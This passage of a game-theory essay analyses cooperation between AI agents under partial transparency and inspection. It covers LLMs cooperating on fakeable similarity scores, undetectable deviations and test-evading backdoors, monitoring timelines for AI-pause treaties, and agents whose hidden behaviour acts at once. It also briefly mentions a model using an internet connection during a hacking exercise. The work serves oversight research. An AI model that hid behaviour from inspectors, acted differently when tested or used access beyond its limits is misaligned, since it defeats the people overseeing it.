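Suppose B tries to cheat a little by lowering its threshold to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so B's agent cooperates 80 per cent of the time and A's agent 90 per cent. B gets 3 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.9, which is less than before. The lower threshold makes B's agent less cooperative but also less like A's, so A's agent cooperates less too.

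Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, such agents can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than it could secure against a hostile opponent. In certain symmetric games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, a measure that meets a few natural conditions also helps the players choose between settlements, because it leaves only one best equilibrium, which treats both players equally. But if the measure gives no information about the agents, only the equilibria of the original game remain.

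*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) gave similarity scores to nine language models playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Six always defected at a score of 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, with most of the change complete by 60 to 80 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80 per cent, where it did so 70 per cent of the time, but it never cooperated at higher scores.

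These scores differed from the thresholds because the experimenters fixed each score before the model chose, so defecting could not lower it. A model that cooperated was apparently reasoning that a similar player would probably make the same choice. Anyone who can fake the score could easily exploit such a model. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 even responded to scores that were random noise, and three models cooperated after learning only that a score existed but was unavailable.

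### A model of partial transparency

A similarity score is one kind of partial information about another agent. Duclaux and colleagues have a more general model, which works in four steps.

1. Each player submits a program from a finite list that both of them know.
2. A fixed rule turns B's program into a belief, which gives a probability for every program on the list. A's program receives this belief instead of B's code. A similar rule produces a belief about A's program for B's.
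3. Each program chooses an action using only the belief it received.
4. The players get the payoffs of the original game.

Under full transparency, the belief always assigns a probability of 100 per cent to the program B submitted. With no transparency, A's program receives the same belief whatever B submits. Between these extremes, if B submits FairBot, A's program might receive a belief that assigns 70 per cent to FairBot, 20 per cent to a version of tit for tat, and 10 per cent to a program that always defects.

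Each program in the study works out what it would do against every program on the list and adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called its caution. With the belief above, a FairBot would cooperate with the first two programs, which have a total probability of 0.9, so it cooperates if its caution is 0.8 but not if it is 0.95. Unlike the original FairBot, it can lose by cooperating, because B may have submitted the defector.

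### Changes that the other side cannot see

An undetectable deviation changes what an agent does without changing anything the other side observes. In the model, B has undetectable deviations if, for every program it might submit and every belief that program might receive, B can find another program that looks the same to A and takes whatever action B wants.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, inspection does not change the outcomes of the pure equilibria, in which no player chooses its program at random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the outcome is still mutual defection.

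To prove this, suppose that in some pure equilibrium between programs, B could do better by changing its action while A's stayed the same. B could then switch to a program that takes the better action but looks the same to A. A's program would receive the same belief and act as before, so B would gain. But no player can gain by switching programs in an equilibrium, so B's action must already be a best reply to A's. The same is true of A, and two actions that are best replies to each other form an equilibrium of the original game. Conversely, every pure equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when the players submit programs, because they can submit ones that ignore their beliefs and take those actions.

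In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both sides defect in every pure equilibrium even if only one side has undetectable deviations. If that side is B, the same argument shows that B defects. A then defects as well, because a program that always defects guarantees A a payoff of at least 0.

Duclaux and colleagues describe an agent that others can test but not read. If A sees only how B's agent behaves on a list of test inputs, B can change how the agent behaves on any other input without A noticing. The tests can deter B only if its agent can't tell a real situation from a test. Backdoors like those Goldwasser and colleagues constructed raise the same difficulty.

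The theorem applies only to deviations that A has no chance of noticing, and it does not show that real agents have any. If A has even a small chance of noticing a change, the inspection game gives a better idea of what A needs. The theorem also takes the payoffs of the original game as given. If A can punish B afterwards, those payoffs should include the punishment, and cooperation may then be an equilibrium without any inspection.

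### How much transparency the programs needed

To find out what happens between the extremes, Duclaux and colleagues ran simulations with the eight programs from their earlier tests. They based each belief on the distance between programs, giving the most weight to programs close to the real one. A single setting controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. One measure of distance counts the opponents against which two programs act differently. The other counts the edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to the length of the longer one.

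They define transparency as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that a signal removes on average:

transparency = 1 − (uncertainty after the signal)/(uncertainty before it).

If all eight programs are equally likely, the uncertainty before the signal is 3 bits, since three yes-or-no answers can pick out one program from eight. A signal that revealed only which half of the list the program was in would remove 1 of the 3 bits, so its transparency would be one third.

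The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium. The researchers tested values 0.01 apart.

| Caution | Signals based on behaviour | Signals based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. With caution at 0.8 and signals based on behaviour, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations almost always ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled without settling. Mutual defection was an equilibrium at every level of transparency, even above the thresholds.

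The jump is sharp partly because each program compares a total with a fixed level, so a tiny increase in the total can turn defection into cooperation. The result also depends on one answer to the unsolved problem about proof length that affected the earlier simulations. Under the other possible answer, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no single threshold.

When caution is 1, a program cooperates only if it assigns probability 1 to facing a program it would cooperate with. The signals in these simulations do not completely rule out any program until transparency reaches 1. Even at 0.99, a program assigns a small probability to the other always defecting, which is enough to prevent cooperation. A signal that ruled out every dangerous program might allow cooperation even if it left some doubt about which harmless program B had submitted.

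None of these thresholds transfers to neural networks. The simulations used eight programs, all known in advance and equally likely, and nobody could write a ninth to imitate one of the others. There is no such list of the neural networks B might build. Duclaux and colleagues say much work remains to connect their toy programs to large networks and suggest interpretability research could help.

The measure would also mislead an inspector, because it reflects how much A learns, not whether A learns what matters. Suppose an agent's behaviour depends on 1,000 equally uncertain yes-or-no facts. An inspector who learned 999 of them would achieve a transparency of 0.999, but the missing fact might be whether the agent attacks when its rival is weak.

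### Noticing a violation before it matters

Cold War inspection could work even if inspectors missed a good deal, because most violations, like the radar near Krasnoyarsk, took years to yield an advantage. Inspectors only had to find them in time for a response.

Avenhaus analyses a simple version of this problem. Suppose a state diverts nuclear material, and the benefit grows steadily until someone notices, reaching 1 after a full year. Inspectors always find the diversion at the end of the year, and the state then incurs a penalty of 0.6. With no other inspections, diverting material from the start brings a net gain of 0.4. One perfect inspection halfway through the year limits any diversion to six months. The benefit is then at most 0.5, less than the penalty, so the state has no reason to divert. If the extra inspection finds only half of diversions, the best time for it is four months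 into the year. The state can then expect a diversion to last eight months on average, for a net gain of about 0.07, so the inspection no longer deters it.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two countries that agree to pause the development of advanced AI. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country. A country that secretly resumes development gets 3.2 if the other doesn't find out in time and 1 if it does. The gain from cheating undetected (g) is therefore 0.7, the loss from being caught (L) is 1.5, and monitoring needs about a 32 per cent chance (0.7/2.2) of finding a violation in time.

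At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. Because the leader has so long to respond, it could deter cheating with monitoring that took 31 months on average to find a violation. But both countries keep acquiring computers during the pause, so a secret project that started later would catch up faster. A project started 24 months into the pause would need only 5.7 months, and deterring it would require monitoring about twice as intensive. With the costs Gan assumes, the agreement stops being worth the cost of monitoring after about 19 months. Halving that cost would extend this to nearly 32 months.

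The payoffs and costs are invented, so the dates are not forecasts. The example also shows that monitoring good enough to deter a violation may not be good enough to prevent one. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. To reduce that to 5 per cent at the start of the pause, monitoring would have to find violations in about four months on average.

Two equally advanced countries would be in a worse position, because any secret progress would put the cheater ahead at once. If any lead were decisive, no amount of monitoring would be enough. Agreement becomes possible again in Gan's model if a cheater needs a long enough lead to gain a decisive advantage.

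### Could one hidden behaviour matter at once?

A hidden behaviour in an AI agent can do all its damage the first time the agent uses it. Until then, the weights may be the only place to observe it. In Gan's example, monitoring deters cheating if the average time to find a violation is no more than about 2.6 times the time available to respond. If an agent could complete a betrayal in one minute, the other side would have to notice it within about 2.6 minutes on average and be able to stop it at once.

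Even a fast betrayal can be deterred if the victim can still punish it later. Missiles could cross between the superpowers in about half an hour, and no treaty inspector could have found a secret decision to launch them, so each side kept forces that could survive an attack and strike back. In the inspection game, this means L stayed large even when detection came too late to prevent the violation.

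The worst case is an act that also destroys the victim's ability to respond. With g still at 1, if A could impose a loss of only 0.1 on B, A would have to catch 91 per cent of violations beforehand. If A could impose no loss, it would have to catch every one. A would then be like a program whose caution is 1, and would need an inspection that left no doubt.

Most agents will not be in a position to cheat in a way that can't be remedied afterwards. An agent that buys office supplies can cheat its supplier in a second, but the supplier can sue. The danger is greatest when an agent controls weapons, critical networks or very large sums of money, or when many copies of one model could act together on a hidden signal.

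A can rely on less reliable inspection if it limits what B's agent can do before anyone checks. With L at 4, A has to catch 96 per cent of violations if the agent can take 100 units in a single step, but only 20 per cent if the agent can take just 1 unit before A has a chance to stop it. For this to work, A has to know every route by which the agent can act, including any route like the internet connection that Claude Mythos 5 used in the British hacking exercise.
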